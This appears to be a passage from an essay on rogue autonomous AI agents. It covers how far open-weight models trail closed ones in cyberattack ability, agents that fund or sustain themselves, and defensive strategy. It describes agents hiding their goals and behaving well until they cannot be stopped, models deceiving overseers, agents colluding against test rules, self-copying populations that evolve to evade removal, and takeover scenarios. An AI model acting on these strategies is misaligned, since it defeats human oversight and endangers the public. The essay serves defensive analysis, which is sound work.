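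*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by counting the days between each open-weight model's release and that of the first public closed model with the same score.

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
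| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Building complete attacks | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after the first public model at its level. By 3 December, it was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed. The 64 days matter more to defenders, because that was all the time they had before anyone could download a model at that level. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That extra time helps only the few defenders who know about those models.

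In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Anthropic used this period by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the writing of patches.

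Even a finished patch can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the change shows where the flaw is. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A hospital that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system would have finished in time at any lag in the 2025 range, but would be two months late at a lag of four months.

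Early agents are therefore only modestly capable because of when they appear. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack that GLM-5.2 later failed to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, but an attacker could do much the same to an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra was in use by October, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between February and May 2027.

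If human-launched agents keep trailing the best closed models by several months, the lesson about modest capability will still hold relative to those models, even as the agents become dangerous. An agent launched on a stolen copy of a leading model would refute that lesson.

### Cheaper models and human backing

A more capable agent can do more for itself and may also cost less to run. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, on tasks that both models solved every time. Toner points out that once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. An agent that can't cover its running costs this year might be able to next year on the same income, although competition from other agents could reduce what it earns.

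An autonomous agent could also steal money, and one that stole enough would not need a sponsor. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a capable unleashed agent to North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and expect such an agent to spend what it steals on more ambitious projects.

Researchers could test whether agents still need human backing by looking for ones whose operators have stopped paying for them and repairing them. If such agents usually stop running, as Spore.fun's descendants did even with developers on hand, then human backing is still necessary. If some survive for months, adjusting to lost accounts and changed prices, defenders can no longer rely on an agent stopping when its operator loses interest.

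### Agents with a reason to wait

A criminal's agent has no reason to wait until it can win, because the criminal wants money now and can try again with a better model if the attack fails. Criminals launch such attacks as soon as they seem worth trying, so the attacks give defenders a fairly current picture of what agents can do.

An agent with a long-term goal of its own might do better to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Defenders would have little or no warning. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites research in which large models deceived the people overseeing them and hid their real objectives. We can learn very little about this danger from early criminal agents, because nobody gave them a reason to wait.

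Waiting is also risky, because the developer may replace the model within months or a rival agent with different goals may act first. OpenAI's agents didn't wait, but they were only trying to get answers to a test, so they had little to gain from waiting.

Searches of old logs can show how far the lesson about traces holds. The lesson would gain support if the searches mostly found activity that somebody had noticed at the time. If they keep finding activity that everyone missed, as OpenAI's search did with the Medicare incident, many rogue agents are probably less visible than the known ones. Logs won't expose an agent that is still behaving well. To detect one, researchers have to compare how a model acts when it seems to be watched with how it acts when it doesn't.

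### When there is nobody to arrest

Investigators have seldom identified an operator who was hiding, and better agents may make fewer of the mistakes that exposed people like knaithe. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers will be more willing to strike if they expect to stay anonymous. They also worry that a state that can't tell who attacked it could end up in conflict with a rival power.

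The threat of arrest and punishment only deters people who fear it. Generous and colleagues write that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. So practice from early cases at working with hosting companies and model vendors is more useful against an agent that no longer needs its operator than practice at finding people.

For agents that still have operators, a run of convictions followed by fewer launches would suggest that identifying the people behind them works. For agents that no longer have operators, the test is whether the agent stops after police arrest the person who launched it. There is no public example of either.

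### Rehearsals with real agents

Weak rogue agents give defenders practice. They learn which alerts matter and whom to call at other companies, and they find gaps in their defenses while the damage is still small. If agents keep getting stuck when they try to open accounts, defenders also learn which checks are worth strengthening.

Laboratory tests can't fully replace this experience. The simulated networks in AISI's July comparison had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so nobody got practice at stopping the attacker. A company could add its own security team to such a test, but the team would know it was an exercise.

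The rehearsal argument depends on people changing what they do after early cases, and there are a few signs that they do. Hugging Face changed its alarms after the July breach. AISI stopped its own evaluations promptly on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach, and the publicity may have made its staff quicker to act. The argument will look strong if organizations that have never had a breach also respond faster as the agents they face become more capable, and much weaker if another company lets a similar alert pass for three weeks.

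Early cases may also cause roughly the right amount of public alarm. That is a poor reason for defenders to hold back against the first self-copying agents, though some people hope they won't suppress them too well, because a visible and mildly harmful population would make the danger obvious. If defenders try their best and still fail, that will be enough to warn the public. If they hold back, people will lose money in the meantime, the population might become much harder to remove, and the public may not react in proportion.

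Toner thinks adaptation is a reasonable strategy against misuse because people have long experience with technologies that give bad actors new tools. She is much less confident that it would work against machines more capable than we are, because nobody has experience with those.

### Clumsy agents are easier to find

The known cases are not a fair sample of all rogue agents. Suppose half of all rogue agents are clumsy and half are skillful, and investigators find 50 percent of the clumsy ones but only 5 percent of the skillful ones. About 91 percent of the known agents will then be clumsy, and anyone who judged the whole population by them would wrongly think skillful agents were rare.

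Detection rates are unknown, but two independent searches of the same records can show roughly how many agents were missed. Say one team finds 20 agents, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's agents, so if it was equally likely to find any agent, its 15 are about half of the total. That puts the total at about 30, of which the two teams together found 25. The true number is probably higher because the agents that hide best tend to escape both teams.

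Better detection would show how serious the bias is. If improved searches mainly find agents more skillful than those already known, the early sample was misleading, but if they keep finding equally clumsy ones, it was more representative than it seemed.

### Quiet months and Black October

Repeated harmless failures can make people complacent, and so can warnings that don't seem to come true. In April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. After GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little visible effect, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start.

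A wave of critical vulnerabilities in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software followed within weeks, which some people called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his earlier view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. To exploit one of the Firefox flaws, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

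Black October doesn't settle the argument, because defenders look for vulnerabilities too, and a wave of disclosures can mean that people are repairing software faster. Proof that attackers had used an open-weight model to cause large losses would be better evidence for the warnings.

The first quiet month was weak evidence too. Suppose we think it equally likely that a new model causes one serious attack every three months on average, at random times, and that it causes none. Even if the model is dangerous, the chance of a quiet first month is

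e^(−1/3) ≈ 72%

A quiet month should therefore raise our confidence that the model is harmless only from 50 to 58 percent, and six quiet months should raise it to 88 percent. But by then a stronger open-weight model will probably be available, and the quiet months are much weaker evidence that the new model is harmless.

We can check for complacency by watching what organizations do after a quiet period. If they cut monitoring or loosen approval rules while models keep improving, they have wrongly concluded from harmless failures that later ones will be harmless too.

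### What survives a removal

If agents copy themselves, the copies' files may differ slightly. Defenders remove the easiest copies to find first, so the remaining ones could be better at avoiding removal.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 10 are evasive. In each round, defenders remove 90 percent of the ordinary agents and 50 percent of the evasive ones. Each survivor then makes two copies of itself, so one agent becomes three.

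| Round | Ordinary agents | Evasive agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 297 | 15 | 312 |
| 2 | 89 | 23 | 112 |
| 3 | 27 | 34 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | 59 |
| 5 | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| 6 | 1 | 114 | 115 |

The number of evasive agents grows from the beginning, but the total number of agents falls by 94 percent over four rounds, so defenders could easily believe they had won. To eliminate the evasive agents, defenders would have to remove more than two-thirds of them each round. They can learn little about whether they are doing so from their average success against all agents.

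Real populations may not behave like this. Most changes to an agent's files will probably do nothing or break something, and many lines of copies will die out by chance. An agent also can't become much more capable than the model it uses by editing its files. Selection might even make agents less harmful, since a copy that quietly pays for its server will attract less attention than one that robs people.

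Spore.fun copied, varied and selected agents, but it selected those whose coins sold well, which has little to do with escaping defenders. Nobody appears to have documented a population of agents evolving outside a laboratory to escape removal. Investigators could look for this by comparing the files of copies captured at different times. Inherited edits that make later copies harder to remove would be evidence of evolution, and copies that still match the original release would be evidence against it.

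### One release against many defenders

Defenders can learn from a failure only if they get another chance. Hendrycks and colleagues call demonstrations like ChaosGPT "impotent" but warn that if one sufficiently powerful system gets loose, people may never regain control. In their simplest scenario, the agent hacks humanoid robots, uses them to make and spread biological weapons, and gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. This would take much better robots than exist today, but they offer it only as one example, and their general point doesn't depend on robots. Having stopped many weak agents is little reassurance if the next one can do irreversible harm before anyone stops it.

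*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which the players tried to contain a rogue AI. They shut it down internationally, but only after a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. That was their own judgment of an imaginary situation, but it illustrates how a late shutdown could fail.

The usual reply is that a rogue agent would also have to contend with other AI systems. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, thinks an agent's chance of taking over the world depends mostly on how capable it is compared with other systems. If thousands of companies and governments have comparable systems, an agent that would have been unstoppable in 2023 might be fairly ordinary by the time it appears. On this view, the greater danger is that one system gets far ahead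 of the rest.

Defenders can be at a disadvantage even when their AI systems are comparable to the attacker's. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, where a pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and in power and water systems, which often run for years on unpatched software. They accept that frequently updated programs, such as Chrome, are more resilient. The argument that defenders will have comparable systems is therefore more convincing for an agent that attacks browsers than for one that attacks a power grid.

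The reply also assumes that other AI systems would help people. OpenAI's agents coordinated against the rules of their test, but they all came from the same developer, so this doesn't show that systems from different companies, with different goals, would cooperate against humans. Still, if defenders all relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect many defenders at once.

Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. But a company has no built-in way to recognize a stranger's helpful agent, as the body does with its own cells. A trusted organization could give defensive agents short-lived signed credentials, and the agents could shut themselves down when these expired. Even so, they could remove rogue agents only from machines whose owners had let them in, while a worm can spread without permission. They would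 also have to identify rogue agents mostly by behavior, and could block legitimate software that opens accounts or starts servers automatically.

Researchers could safely gather evidence on whether one release would be irreversible by running an experiment like Guan and colleagues' worm on a closed network with defensive agents present. They could give the defenders the same model as the worm in some runs and an older one in others, and vary how long the worm spreads before the defense begins. If defenders with the same model usually cleared the network even after a late start, that would support the reply that defenders with comparable systems could contain a release. If they usually failed, having comparable systems would not be enough.
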